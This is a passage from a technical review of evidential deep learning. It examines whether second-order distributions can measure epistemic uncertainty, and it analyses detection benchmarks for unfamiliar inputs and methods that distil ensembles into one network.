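where m is the mean of Q. The right-hand side contains nothing else about Q. Consider one forecaster who knows nothing about a coin and holds the belief Beta(1, 1), and another who is almost sure that it is fair and holds the belief Beta(100, 100). Both give the next flip a 50% chance of landing heads, so every possible report has the same expected loss for both of them. A loss on single labels cannot make Beta(1, 1) the only best report for one forecaster and Beta(100, 100) the only best report for the other. No strictly proper second-order rule exists, whatever the loss.

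The 2023 paper reaches this conclusion through a longer proof and also makes a stronger claim. According to its theorem for classification, certain losses cannot be proper even in the weak sense, which requires only that no other report have a lower expected loss than the honest one. One condition of the theorem covers continuous losses that fall exactly when the reported mean gives the observed label a higher probability. With two classes, the squared error of the reported mean meets this condition, yet it is weakly proper, because a forecaster whose belief has a mean of 0.7 minimizes expected loss by reporting any distribution with that mean. The proof needs a belief whose mean is below a certain bound, but for this loss the bound is half the mean itself, so no such belief exists. The stronger claim is therefore false for this loss, but the main conclusion, that no strictly proper loss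 can elicit epistemic uncertainty from labels, does not depend on it.

Shen and colleagues argue that the 2023 result has limited relevance because evidential methods minimise a KL divergence from a target distribution. Their argument holds for distillation, where an ensemble provides the draws of probability vectors that labels cannot.

But the objection does not work for standard evidential losses. Their target for one example is Dir(α_0 + νe_y), which depends only on the label and constants. The KL divergence from that target is therefore a loss on a reported distribution and a label, which is the kind of loss the 2023 paper analyses.

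### Draws from retrained networks

Bengs and colleagues concluded in both papers that learning about epistemic uncertainty cannot be frequentist and must involve a prior. Two years after the first paper, all three joined Jürgens and Meinert in proposing a frequentist reference, the spread of predictions from networks trained on fresh data sets. The positions are compatible if one distinguishes η(x), which is fixed, from its estimate, which changes with each new training set. Retraining therefore produces a sample of probability vectors, but each draw requires an entire data set, which contains far more information than a single label.

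Jürgens and colleagues attribute epistemic uncertainty to both the variance and the squared bias of an estimate, but the width of this reference shows only the variance. If the true probabilities follow a curve and the model can only fit straight lines, the retrained models may all give nearly the same wrong answer. Detecting this bias requires the true probabilities, which a simulation provides but hospital data do not.

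Their theorem about penalised losses is also weaker than their conclusion suggests. They prove that, for any source of data, the evidential distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input. They choose a λ small enough to make the "uncertainty budget" inadequate, so the proof doesn't show how good the match could be at a better value. For one repeated coin, the match can be very good, since λ = 1/N gives almost the right spread. Theorem 5.1 and the simulation support the case against a single λ for many different inputs more than this theorem does.

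### Why deep evidential regression seems to work

Deep evidential regression faces the same problem with numerical outcomes, since one predicted Student-t curve is compatible with very different epistemic uncertainties.

Amini and colleagues' benchmark results cannot show which of those uncertainties is right. They compared their method with dropout sampling and an ensemble, each using five predictions per input, on nine standard regression data sets. The evidential network had the best negative log-likelihood, or statistically tied for it, on every data set, and predicted in roughly a quarter to a third of the time. But negative log-likelihood measures how well the predicted curve fits the outcomes, so it would be the same for any split of the uncertainty that leaves the curve unchanged.

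Their better evidence for the epistemic score comes from a small artificial problem in which the outcome is x³ plus noise. The training inputs lie between −4 and 4, and the score rises outside this range. Meinert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 training points and 50 networks with different starting weights, and found the same pattern with some variation between networks. They then followed the parameters during training to find out what caused it.

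Their explanation starts with the penalty, λ|y − γ|(2v + a), where γ is the prediction and v and a are the pseudo-counts. Its slope with respect to v is 2λ|y − γ|, so training lowers v fastest where the prediction error is largest. Errors are large in the first few passes through the data. As they shrink, v changes more slowly. The final v therefore mostly reflects how quickly the network learned to predict outcomes near that input. Inputs where learning was slow end up with a small v and a high epistemic score.

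This may also explain the rise outside the training range. The curve x³ is steepest at the ends of the range, where early errors are likely to be large. A network that has learned to lower v towards the ends may keep lowering it beyond them.

Speed of learning can be a useful warning sign, but it does not measure how much a prediction would improve with more data. Meinert and colleagues conclude that only relative changes in the score are meaningful.

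The penalty alone would not produce a usable score. When Meinert and colleagues tried a simpler loss in which v appears only in the penalty, the optimiser quickly pushed v almost to zero. In the original loss, v also affects the width of the Student-t curve, √(b(1 + v)/(av)). While errors are large, a wider curve fits better, so the main loss and the penalty both push v down. Once the curve is too wide, lowering v further would increase the main loss. By the time the width is right, the errors are small and the penalty has little effect. The method works because training slows well before it reaches the minimum of the loss.

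The aleatoric score is wrong in this experiment too. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the standard formula, √(b/(a − 1)), gives values that peak at roughly 0.7. The width of the Student-t curve is close to 3, so Meinert and colleagues propose using it as the aleatoric score and 1/√v as the epistemic score. The new aleatoric score is an improvement because the outcomes determine the width of the curve. The outcomes still do not determine v, so the new epistemic score remains a heuristic.

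Noise can also raise the epistemic score, since noisy outcomes produce large errors and large errors lower v. Meinert and colleagues demonstrated this with data that was ten times noisier in one half of the input range. They reduced the effect by dividing the error in the penalty by the width of the Student-t curve, so that an error counts as large only relative to the expected noise. *DeepUQ* (2024), a study of aleatoric uncertainty, uses a penalty of this form in training.

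Another proposed correction replaces the factor 2v + a with v + 2a. Meinert and Lavin argued in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) that this is the better total because, in the Bayesian model behind the method, v counts virtual measurements of the mean and 2a counts virtual measurements of the variance. A more basic conflict remains with either factor. A network with no uncertainty about the mean and variance of the outcomes would need an infinite v to express this, which would make the penalty infinite for any noisy outcome.

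### Checking the width with single labels

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) tries to test the width instead of training it. A classifier is calibrated in the ordinary sense if the event happens 70% of the time among inputs to which it gives a 70% probability. The paper defines "epistemic calibration" by grouping inputs for which the model predicts the same second-order distribution. Within each group, the frequency of the event must equal the mean of that distribution.

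Hoarau's criterion is a stricter test than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model predicts a mean of 0.7 for two equally large groups, with a narrow distribution for one and a wide distribution for the other. If the event happens 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, the errors cancel, so ordinary calibration misses them. Hoarau's criterion detects them because it checks each group separately.

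But the criterion does not test whether either distribution has the right width. If a model passes, multiplying all its Beta parameters by 100 changes neither the groups nor the means, so the new model passes too, with about a tenth of the standard deviation. Hoarau also states the condition in a form that seems to involve the width:

E_Q[(f − π)²] = Var_Q(π),

where f is the frequency of the event in the group and π is its probability under Q. The left-hand side equals (f − m)² + Var_Q(π), where m is the mean of Q, so the equation holds whenever f = m, however large the variance. Hoarau reports substantial differences between methods with similar predictive performance. By this algebra, a failure of the equation reveals an error in the mean within some group, which is worth knowing but says nothing about whether the model has expressed the right amount of ignorance.

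### Several labels for each input

Single labels reveal only a mean, but two independent labels for the same input reveal more. For example, two large bags might hold coins that all look alike. One bag contains only fair coins. In the other, half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Flipping each coin once gives about 50% heads for both bags. Flipping each coin twice distinguishes them, because the two flips always match in the second bag but match only about half the time in the first.

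| Bag | Heads on one flip | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Two-headed and two-tailed coins | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the first bag the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second it is epistemic, because inspecting both sides of a coin would remove it. If p is the heads probability of a randomly chosen coin, with mean m, the chance of two heads is

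E[p²] = m² + Var(p).

The pairs therefore determine the variance. For a Beta distribution, the mean m and the variance fix the total evidence, S = m(1 − m)/Var(p) − 1. If half of all flips land heads and 30% of pairs are two heads, the variance is 0.05 and S is 4, which gives Beta(2, 2). A network can learn S by predicting pairs, for instance with the loss −log E_Q[π_{y1}π_{y2}], where y1 and y2 are the two labels. Three labels per input would also determine the average of p³, and more labels would determine the averages of higher powers. Johnson and colleagues proposed learning from pairs in 2024, and Ahdritz and colleagues have used several labels per input in work on higher-order calibration.

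This is consistent with η(x) being fixed at each input. Each coin has one heads probability, but that probability varies between coins the network cannot tell apart, and the second-order distribution can describe this variation. Unlike the width in a standard evidential network, the width of this distribution can be right or wrong, and anyone with paired labels can check it.

If two radiologists independently label each scan, the pairs of labels can show how much the probability of a positive label varies between scans that look alike to the network. More training data may help the network distinguish those scans, which would reduce the width. But the loss for a pair, like the loss for a single label, does not depend on the number of training examples, so the width still cannot measure how reliable the estimate of this variation is.

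The labels also need to be independent. If the second radiologist has seen the first one's answer, the two will agree too often, and the network will treat ordinary ambiguity as something it could learn. A second label is impossible for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a particular patient survives an operation.

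## Why do evidential networks still detect unfamiliar inputs?

Labels do not determine how wide a second-order distribution should be, yet many evidential networks reliably output wider distributions for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. They can detect unfamiliar images even when the amounts of evidence are wrong, because detection only requires these images to receive less total evidence than familiar ones.

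### How well the methods detect

In 2024, Shen and colleagues compared six evidential methods that learn from labels. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, and mixed the 10,000 test images with 10,000 foreign ones. The foreign images came from four sources: house numbers (SVHN), greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographs of a wider range of objects (TinyImageNet), and the test images after blurring, pixel shuffling and contrast changes. All images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the published figures are averages over five training runs.

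The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four sources, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, mutual information | CIFAR-10, differential entropy | CIFAR-100, mutual information | CIFAR-100, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 94.3 | 94.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Squared error (Sensoy et al.) | 92.9 | 93.1 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| Posterior Networks | 91.8 | 92.7 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
| Fisher-weighted squared error (Deng et al.) | 89.9 | 91.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
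| Prior Networks, 2019 | 76.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Natural Posterior Networks | 20.0 | 63.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the top four methods detect unfamiliar images well. They score lowest on TinyImageNet, at 86% to 87% by mutual information, and highest on the corrupted images, at 95% to 99%.

The CIFAR-100 results are much weaker, and no method averages more than 71%. The method of Sensoy and colleagues separates corrupted images from clean ones with an AUROC of 98.7% on CIFAR-10 but 50.5% on CIFAR-100, no better than chance. The networks classified only 54% to 63% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 83% to 90% for CIFAR-10. They probably assigned little evidence to many familiar images too, which would make unfamiliar ones harder to detect.

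Natural Posterior Networks have an AUROC of 20% on CIFAR-10 when mutual information is the uncertainty score, so they usually rank a familiar image as more uncertain than an unfamiliar one. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 80%, but a user would need unfamiliar examples to discover that it was backwards. Shen and colleagues do not explain this result, and it does not fit their summary that the classical methods perform comparably with or without a density model.

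With ten classes and no Dirichlet parameter below 1, mutual information varies by less than a fifth between distributions with the same total evidence, so it ranks images almost entirely by S(x). Differential entropy also depends strongly on the class probabilities. It is −2.27 for Dir(10,10,10) and −4.80 for Dir(28,1,1), although both have a total of 30. These networks most likely gave foreign images more total evidence than familiar ones but spread it over more classes. That would make mutual information rank the images backwards while differential entropy still did slightly better than chance.

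### Ranking and size

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when their size is badly wrong. Suppose a network gives every scan from a familiar machine a total evidence of 10,000 and every scan from a new machine 5,000. The AUROC is 100%. But for a condition with a predicted probability of 0.5, the standard deviations of that probability are 0.005 and 0.007. Taken at face value, these values imply almost no uncertainty about the probability for either machine, as if the network had 5,000 relevant observations for a scan from a machine it has never encountered.

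A hospital can still use this network if it sets the threshold by rank. It could run the network on familiar scans that the network wasn't trained on, find the level that only 5% of them exceed, and refer every scan above that level to a radiologist. This would catch all the scans from the new machine.

A threshold fixed in advance would not work. *Evidential Spectrum-Aware Contrastive Learning for OOD Detection in Dynamic Graphs* (2025), which detects unfamiliar data in networks of connections that change over time, gives the example of flagging an input when its uncertainty score exceeds 0.5. If the prior is flat, that score is the vacuity C/S, and with two classes it exceeds 0.5 only when S is below 4. The scans from the new machine have a vacuity of 0.0004, so the rule would miss all of them.

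### Total evidence as energy

Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks are best understood as a version of an existing detection method. Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for ordinary classifiers (they are not the Liu and colleagues who defend the Bayesian reading). Their detector computes a quantity called the free energy from the logits. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the formula as

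E(x) = −T log Σ exp(z_c(x)/T),

where T is a temperature that rescales the logits. A higher energy means that the input is more likely to be foreign. With T = 1, the sum is the denominator of the softmax function.

An evidential network that sets α_c = exp(z_c) has the same sum as its total evidence, so

E(x) = −log S(x).

Mutual information is roughly inversely proportional to S when S is large, so it ranks inputs in nearly the same order as the energy does.

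The training losses are similar too. Weitang Liu and colleagues also proposed fine-tuning a classifier with the loss

cross-entropy + τ { E[max(0, E(x) − m_id)²] + E_foreign[max(0, m_ood − E(x))²] }.

The cross-entropy term trains the network to predict the class probabilities. The first squared term pushes the energy of familiar inputs below m_id, the second pushes the energy of unfamiliar inputs above m_ood, and τ weights both terms. To match an evidential loss, Shen and colleagues set m_id to −log(1/λ) and m_ood to −log C. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, these levels are about −9.2 and −2.3, which correspond to a total evidence of 10,000 for familiar inputs and 10 for unfamiliar ones.

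The reverse-KL loss closely, but not exactly, matches the energy loss. In the energy loss, the penalty on familiar inputs is zero once S exceeds 1/λ, so additional evidence does not increase it. The reverse-KL loss reaches its minimum at C + 1/λ and rises slowly beyond that point.

A more important limit is that the equation E(x) = −log S(x) is an identity. It shows that the two kinds of detector use the same number, but it cannot explain why that number is lower for unfamiliar images. The energy interpretation needs support from experiments that change only the Dirichlet part of the method.

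### Changing λ and the loss

Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Smaller values of λ gave better detection on the same four foreign sources, measured by average AUROC.

Interpreting the outputs as energies explains this fairly well. A ten-class network has an energy of −2.3 when its output is the flat prior. For familiar images, the loss sets a target energy of −3.0 at λ = 0.1, −4.7 at 0.01, −6.9 at 0.001 and −9.2 at 0.0001. A wider gap between the flat prior's energy and the target does not in itself raise AUROC, but real outputs scatter around their targets, and a wider gap lets them scatter further before the energies of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

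The same result makes it harder to interpret the width as a measure of ignorance. In the coin example, the λ that matches the Bayesian posterior depends on the number of flips, so if good detection came from measuring epistemic uncertainty well, the best λ should depend on the amount of data. Instead, detection was best at the smallest value tried. The benchmark uses that value by default, and because the ablation used the same foreign images, the benchmark figures may slightly overstate detection performance.

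Another ablation replaced the reverse-KL loss with a squared error on the logarithms of the parameters:

E‖log α(x) − log(α_0 + e_y/λ)‖².

This loss trains the network to output a large number for the correct class and small numbers for the others, without using a Dirichlet distribution or a divergence. When the label is certain, it has the same minimum as the reverse-KL loss. Shen and colleagues retrained all four reverse-KL methods with it and found comparable detection on real images and similar uncertainty maps on artificial data.

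The reverse-KL and squared-error losses differ when labels are ambiguous. For class probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a flat prior and λ = 0.01, the reverse-KL optimum is Dir(71, 21, 11), whose parameters sum to 103. The squared error averages logarithms, so its optimum is about Dir(25.3, 2.5, 1.6), whose parameters sum to about 29, and the predicted probability of the first class rises to 86%. A detector trained with the squared error would partly confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. Few CIFAR-10 images are truly ambiguous, so the benchmark hardly tests this difference.

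The swap is still the best evidence for the energy interpretation. It shows that a loss that pushes total evidence towards a large constant on familiar images detects unfamiliar ones about as well, so detection on these data does not depend on Bayesian or variational methods.

### What the loss leaves open

The energy loss and Prior Networks both have a term for foreign inputs. Belief Matching, the method of Sensoy and colleagues and Posterior Networks have no such term, so two networks that agree on every training image have the same loss even if one gives house numbers a total evidence of 10 and the other gives them a million. These methods therefore don't train networks to reach the hoped-for level of −2.3 on foreign inputs. Yet Belief Matching detects foreign CIFAR-10 images better than any other method in the benchmark table, so the explanation has to lie in how networks generalise.

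Ordinary classifiers raise the same question. Cross-entropy doesn't determine the energy even on training images, because adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not the loss. Yet *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes energy as an effective detector for already trained networks. Something about training or architecture must give unfamiliar images smaller logits, even though the loss doesn't require it.

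Generalisation doesn't always help detect unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues also trained the methods on two-dimensional points from three clusters and mapped the uncertainty over the surrounding area. Prior Networks and the two density-based methods distinguished the clusters from the empty space around them, but Belief Matching did not. On images the order is almost reversed, with Belief Matching ahead of all three.

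The network used for the plane probably fails there because it is piecewise linear. It consists of linear layers with the ReLU function between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Along any straight line away from the data, each logit therefore eventually becomes a linear function of the distance t, z_c = a_c + b_c t. Total evidence is then the sum of exp(a_c + b_c t). If any slope b_c is positive, this sum grows without limit, and the network becomes more certain as inputs move further from the training data.

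Photographs can only be so far from the training data, because pixel values have a fixed range. The network may detect unfamiliar images because it learns features that respond to parts of the training classes, such as fur, wheels or wings. A house number would trigger these features weakly, so its logits would stay small. If so, detection should fail for an unfamiliar image that triggers them strongly, and the weaker results on TinyImageNet, whose photographs include animals and vehicles, fit that prediction. But this does not explain why corrupted images are so easy to detect on CIFAR-10 and so hard on CIFAR-100.

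### Does total evidence follow the density of the data?

Another proposed explanation is that total evidence is low where training examples are sparse. Posterior Networks and Natural Posterior Networks build this idea into the architecture by computing α from an estimated density. If density explained detection, these two methods should detect unfamiliar inputs best. But on CIFAR-10, Posterior Networks do slightly worse than Belief Matching, and Natural Posterior Networks tend to rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images.

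Shen and colleagues looked for the cause by training a Posterior Network that compressed each image to two numbers, so that they could plot the result. The density model worked as intended, with low uncertainty where the training images lay and high uncertainty elsewhere. But the network mapped unfamiliar images to the same region as familiar ones, an effect known as feature collapse.

Training on labels naturally leads to collapse. The compression must keep the properties that separate cats from lorries, but training does not reward keeping a property that separates both from house numbers. Once the compression discards that property, no density estimate can recover it.

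Shen and colleagues present the finding as a sign that density models struggle even in moderately many dimensions. Their plot supports a narrower conclusion, because it shows the density model working after the compression had failed. The plot also uses a tighter bottleneck, with two numbers instead of the six in the main CIFAR-10 benchmark. Posterior Networks reached about 92% on that benchmark, so the collapse there must have been partial.

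The theory also limits the density proposal. At the evidential optimum, the total evidence S(x) is the same for common and rare groups in the training data, so it does not follow density within that data. At most, S(x) could indicate whether an input falls inside or outside the region the training data cover.

Prior Networks learn something like a density, because their foreign training set makes S(x) depend on the share of ordinary examples near x, so their weak results are surprising. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, Shen and colleagues used TinyImageNet as the foreign training set and also tested on it. The Prior Network scored 61.6% by mutual information, below Belief Matching at 71.4%, which had trained on no foreign images.

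Poor training is a better explanation than a flaw in the idea. Shen and colleagues report that the loss fluctuated strongly because the training objectives for familiar and foreign images conflicted, and that they had to choose the final network by its accuracy instead of its loss. They also traced part of the problem to batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and spread over a batch of images. Removing it from two standard architectures improved the detection of foreign images, possibly because the two groups of images have different means and spreads, so rescaling that suits one group distorts the other.

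This finding helps resolve a disagreement between Malinin and Gales and later papers, which reported much worse results for Prior Networks. It also means that the 76% in the benchmark table applies only to one implementation. Other things equal, training on foreign examples gives a network information that it could otherwise get only by luck.

### Where training stops

The course of training may determine the evidence for foreign inputs, since the loss doesn't. A network typically starts with small logits. Each training step raises the evidence for the images in the batch and, to some extent, for other images with similar features. Foreign images share fewer of those features, so their evidence rises less. If training stops early, as it did in the benchmark, the difference remains. Measuring S(x) on familiar and foreign images throughout training would test this idea directly.

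Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, studied a related effect on familiar images. They examined networks that add 1 to each amount of evidence, α_c = e_c + 1, as Sensoy and colleagues do. The signal that corrects a logit during training is then

∂L/∂z_c = (∂L/∂α_c) · (de_c/dz_c).

If e_c = exp(z_c), the last factor equals the evidence, so it goes to zero as the evidence does. If the network uses ReLU, the factor is exactly zero for every negative logit. So when the network assigns a training image no evidence for any class, the image contributes nothing to the gradient, and the network can't learn from its label.

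Their smallest demonstration used four handwritten digits and a ReLU evidential network without the penalty on wrong-class evidence. The network learned two of the digits and assigned no evidence to the other two. Its accuracy stayed at 50% through 100 iterations, while an ordinary classifier soon learned all four. On CIFAR-10, the ReLU version averaged 19.5% accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points, while the exponential version averaged 95.2%.

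This freezing comes from the added 1. In a network that sets α_c = exp(z_c), the gradient of the loss −log(α_y/S) with respect to z_c is α_c/S − 1 for the correct class and α_c/S for the others. This is the same gradient as in an ordinary classifier, and it does not vanish when S is small. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to every evidential network.

Where it does apply, freezing should harm detection, since a familiar image with no evidence gets the same score as an unfamiliar one. Pandey and colleagues counteract freezing by adding the term −(C/S)·z_y to the loss whenever the logit of the correct class is negative. They treat C/S as a weight, so the correction is strongest when the network has no evidence and weakens as evidence grows.

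They tested the effect on networks trained with only five labelled images for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, using house numbers as the foreign images. At a moderate penalty on wrong-class evidence, the extra term raised the AUROC from 63.3% to 88.2%. The detection score was one minus the highest class probability, not total evidence. In the matching classification test, the term also raised accuracy from about 49% to 77% for the exponential version. A network that recognises many more familiar images gives them higher class probabilities, which alone could produce much of the improvement in AUROC. The experiment shows that better learning on familiar data helps detection, but this is compatible with almost any explanation of why foreign images receive low evidence.

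Another of their experiments qualifies the advice to keep the penalty small. They altered CIFAR-100 test images with an adversarial attack, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Without a penalty on wrong-class evidence, accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger but vacuity stayed low, so it did not reveal the errors. A larger penalty made vacuity rise with the attack but reduced accuracy on all images. The finding that smaller is better comes from tests on ordinary foreign images, with values between 0.0001 and 0.1 and a different form of the penalty, so it does not show that the penalty can be dropped.

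The choice of rule for computing evidence can also distort comparisons with other detectors. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) tests several detectors, including an evidential network scored by vacuity. According to the paper's full title, the best detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, relative to the spread of the training features. But the evidential network used the ReLU rule, so it may have been weaker than other evidential networks.

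### Recent uses

Researchers continue to adopt evidential networks, often for tasks close to detection. *Trusted Fake Audio Detection Based on Dirichlet Distribution* (2025) uses Sensoy and colleagues' method to distinguish synthetic speech from real speech. Also in 2025, Li and colleagues introduced information-theoretic evidential deep learning for language models, which tend to become overconfident after fine-tuning on small data sets. Their method limits how much information from the input can reach the evidence, to stop the network from accumulating evidence from accidental patterns.

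Some uses depend on the size of the score as well as its order. Pandey and colleagues built an evidential version of CodeFormer, a system that restores damaged photographs of faces by choosing one of 1,024 learned image fragments for each of 256 positions. Their version uses the top choice where vacuity is below a threshold and blends several candidates, weighted by belief, where it is above. Blending up to ten candidates raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, from 21.79 to 22.33 decibels, compared with 21.90 for the original CodeFormer. The threshold has to suit the network, because the typical level of vacuity changes with the penalty.

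Wang (2026), in *ELECTRIC*, goes further and feeds the score into a calculation. The system reconstructs CT scans by combining the scanner's measurements with an image proposed by a neural network. An evidential regression network supplies both the image and an epistemic score u for each point, and the weight on the proposed image is

w_min + (w_max − w_min)/(1 + κu),

where κ is a constant. The more uncertain the network is about a point, the more the reconstruction relies on the measurements there. If all the scores are too large by the same factor, a smaller κ corrects the error. If the order is right but the proportions are wrong, no choice of κ will give every point the right weight.

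In simulations on scans from patients outside the training set, the score predicted where the proposed image was wrong. The adaptive weights did at least as well as a fixed weight that Wang tuned on validation data, and their performance dropped less when the overall strength was badly chosen. These results support using the score as a guide to error, which is what the system needs. They do not show that the score measures how much more training data would help, and Wang does not claim this. The paper describes evidential outputs as possibly "useful heuristics" that need not be exact Bayesian uncertainties, and recommends that users test them by calibration and error analysis.

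Others who use or extend the method in 2026 are similarly careful. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* discusses evidential learning as a heuristic, and Tang and colleagues call the rule that turns evidence into Dirichlet parameters "heuristically defined", although they then defend a Bayesian derivation. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) is more confident, arguing that the output of a Dirichlet classifier is more than a heuristic because its mean and variance can be interpreted probabilistically.

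A network's success at detecting unfamiliar images cannot show whether the variance of its Dirichlet distributions is right. If the network multiplied all its Dirichlet parameters by 100 at every input, the variance would shrink, but total evidence would still rank the images in the same order.

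## Does restoring model uncertainty repair the measures?

Shen and colleagues propose keeping the evidential network but changing what it learns from. A random procedure first produces many models, and the network then learns to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its total evidence at an input should then depend on how much the models disagree there, rather than on λ.

### Compressing many models into one

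The method has four steps:

1. Train M networks, or obtain M random versions of one network. Shen and colleagues use M = 100.
2. Run every training input x_i through each of them and record the predicted class probabilities, π_i^(m).
3. Train one evidential network to minimise −(1/NM) Σ_i Σ_m log Dir(π_i^(m); α(x_i)), which is small when its Dirichlet distribution has high density at the recorded predictions.
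4. Use only this network, called the student, for new inputs.

Up to a constant, the loss in step 3 is the forward KL divergence from the spread of predictions to the student's distribution. Forward KL works here because it requires only samples from the target, which is all an ensemble supplies. When Prior Networks used it with labels, no single distribution could fit the targets well because they were sharp peaks at different corners of the triangle, whereas here the target is usually one cluster of predictions.

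Suppose there are two classes, and for some input the 100 networks give the first class an average probability of 0.7. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the best-fitting Dirichlet distribution has a total evidence of about 83. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the total is about 2,100.

Training is difficult at first because the networks' predictions for training images lie close to the corners, where an untrained student has little density. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, which introduced the method under the name EnD², solves this with temperature annealing. All logits, including the student's, are divided by a temperature T, which moves the predictions towards the centre of the triangle. T is then lowered to 1. With two classes and T = 5, predictions of 0.99 and 0.999 become 0.71 and 0.80. Shen and colleagues start at T = 5 and reach T = 1 after 30 passes through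 the data for CIFAR-10 and 60 for CIFAR-100.

### Three sources of models

EnD² trains all its networks on the same data from different random starting weights. With a simple model, this produces no disagreement. If 100 copies of a coin model train on the same ten flips, seven of them heads, they all predict a 0.7 probability of heads. Deep networks do disagree, because many solutions fit the same data, but their disagreement does not directly measure how much another sample would have changed the prediction.

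In *Self-Distribution Distillation* (S2D), Fathullah and Gales (2022) get varied predictions from one network by multiplying the signals entering its last layer by random numbers with a mean of 1. Several noisy passes through that layer act as the ensemble, and the same network learns to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits them. This takes little more computation than ordinary training, but the developer chooses the strength of the noise. If the noise multiplies a coin's log-odds by a factor with a standard deviation of 0.2, a predicted heads probability of 0.7 has a standard deviation of about 0.036, whether the model has seen ten flips or ten million. A network may learn to be less sensitive to the noise, but nothing makes that sensitivity depend on the size of the data set.

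Shen and colleagues' new method, Bootstrap Distillation, trains each network on a different random 80% of the training images. The networks' predictions differ partly because their training data differ, and this variation comes closest to the sampling uncertainty that the critics want to measure. Jürgens and colleagues' reference distribution, the spread of networks trained on fresh data sets, inspired the design.

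### Does the score fall by the right amount?

Shen and colleagues repeated their test with increasingly large samples of CIFAR-10. The average mutual information of the Bootstrap Distillation student fell steadily as accuracy rose, whereas it had barely changed for the four older methods. They describe the score as "eventually vanishing", but the test ends at about 10,000 images, so it does not establish this. They leave a proof for large networks to future work.

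A falling score can still be too small. A textbook result on sampling without replacement, which Shen and colleagues do not discuss, gives the size of the error for a simple average. Let s² be the variance of the N observations. The averages of random subsets of size n then have variance

(s²/n)·(1 − n/N).

With n = 0.8N, the variance of the average across subsets is s²/(4N). Across fresh samples, the variance of the full average is s²/N, so the standard deviation across subsets is only half the true value, because the subsets overlap too much to vary as independent samples would. After 1,000 flips of a coin with a heads probability of 0.7, the true standard deviation of the proportion of heads is 0.014, but across subsets it is 0.007. A Dirichlet distribution fitted to the subset proportions has a total evidence of about 4,000, as if there had been four times as many flips.

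The correction is easy for an average, because subsets containing half the data give the right standard deviation, as does the standard bootstrap, which draws N observations with replacement. The factor of two may not hold for neural networks. Randomness in training adds to the spread between separately trained networks, and smaller subsets produce less accurate networks. Comparing the student's width with the spread of networks retrained on fresh data, as Jürgens and colleagues did for older losses, would show how large the error is.

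Another source of error is that the method records the networks' predictions on training images. With 80% subsets, about 80 of the 100 networks have trained on any given training image and may all have memorised its label. The student therefore learns from less disagreement than the networks would show on new images, which none of them has trained on. The problem is probably worse for EnD², where all 100 networks have trained on every training image. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* notes that ensembles typically vary less on training data than on held-out data. In Bootstrap Distillation, about 20 networks at least make their predictions for an image without having trained on it. Recording predictions on extra images that no network has trained on would avoid the problem, and those images would not need labels.

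### Detecting unfamiliar images

The next table compares the three distilled students with Belief Matching, one of the best older methods, on the detection benchmark described earlier. Scores are AUROC percentages, averaged over the four foreign sources.

| Method | CIFAR-10, mutual information | CIFAR-10, differential entropy | CIFAR-100, mutual information | CIFAR-100, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
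| Belief Matching | 94.3 | 94.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| EnD² | 93.3 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 80.9 |
| S2D | 87.8 | 91.1 | 58.8 | 50.5 |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 94.9 | 94.5 | 73.2 | 81.2 |

On CIFAR-10, Bootstrap Distillation beats Belief Matching by only about half a point, and EnD² does slightly worse than Belief Matching. Such a small gain hardly justifies training 100 extra networks. The gains are much larger on CIFAR-100, especially with differential entropy, where both EnD² and Bootstrap Distillation score more than ten points above every older method. But using mutual information, Bootstrap Distillation separates corrupted CIFAR-100 images from clean ones with an AUROC of only 53.4%, compared with 64.8% for Belief Matching.

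On CIFAR-100, EnD² and Bootstrap Distillation also classify more accurately than all the older methods, and this alone may help them detect foreign images. Shen and colleagues could have separated the two effects by testing a student trained only on the ensemble's average prediction, but they did not. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* reports this test for networks trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of scenes as the foreign images. The student trained on the average had a classification error of 28.0%, almost the same as EnD² at 27.9%. But its AUROC was only 73.8%, below the 75.6% of a single ordinary network, while EnD² reached 83.8% and the full ensemble 88.4%. Learning the spread of the ensemble's predictions therefore improves detection by more than better accuracy can explain.

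S2D probably did poorly because of how it was implemented. Shen and colleagues first trained a network with dropout, collected 100 noisy predictions for each image and then trained a separate student, whereas the original method trains teacher and student together. With differential entropy, their CIFAR-100 student scored between 50% and 51% on all four foreign sources, which looks more like the result of failed training than of a weak detection method.

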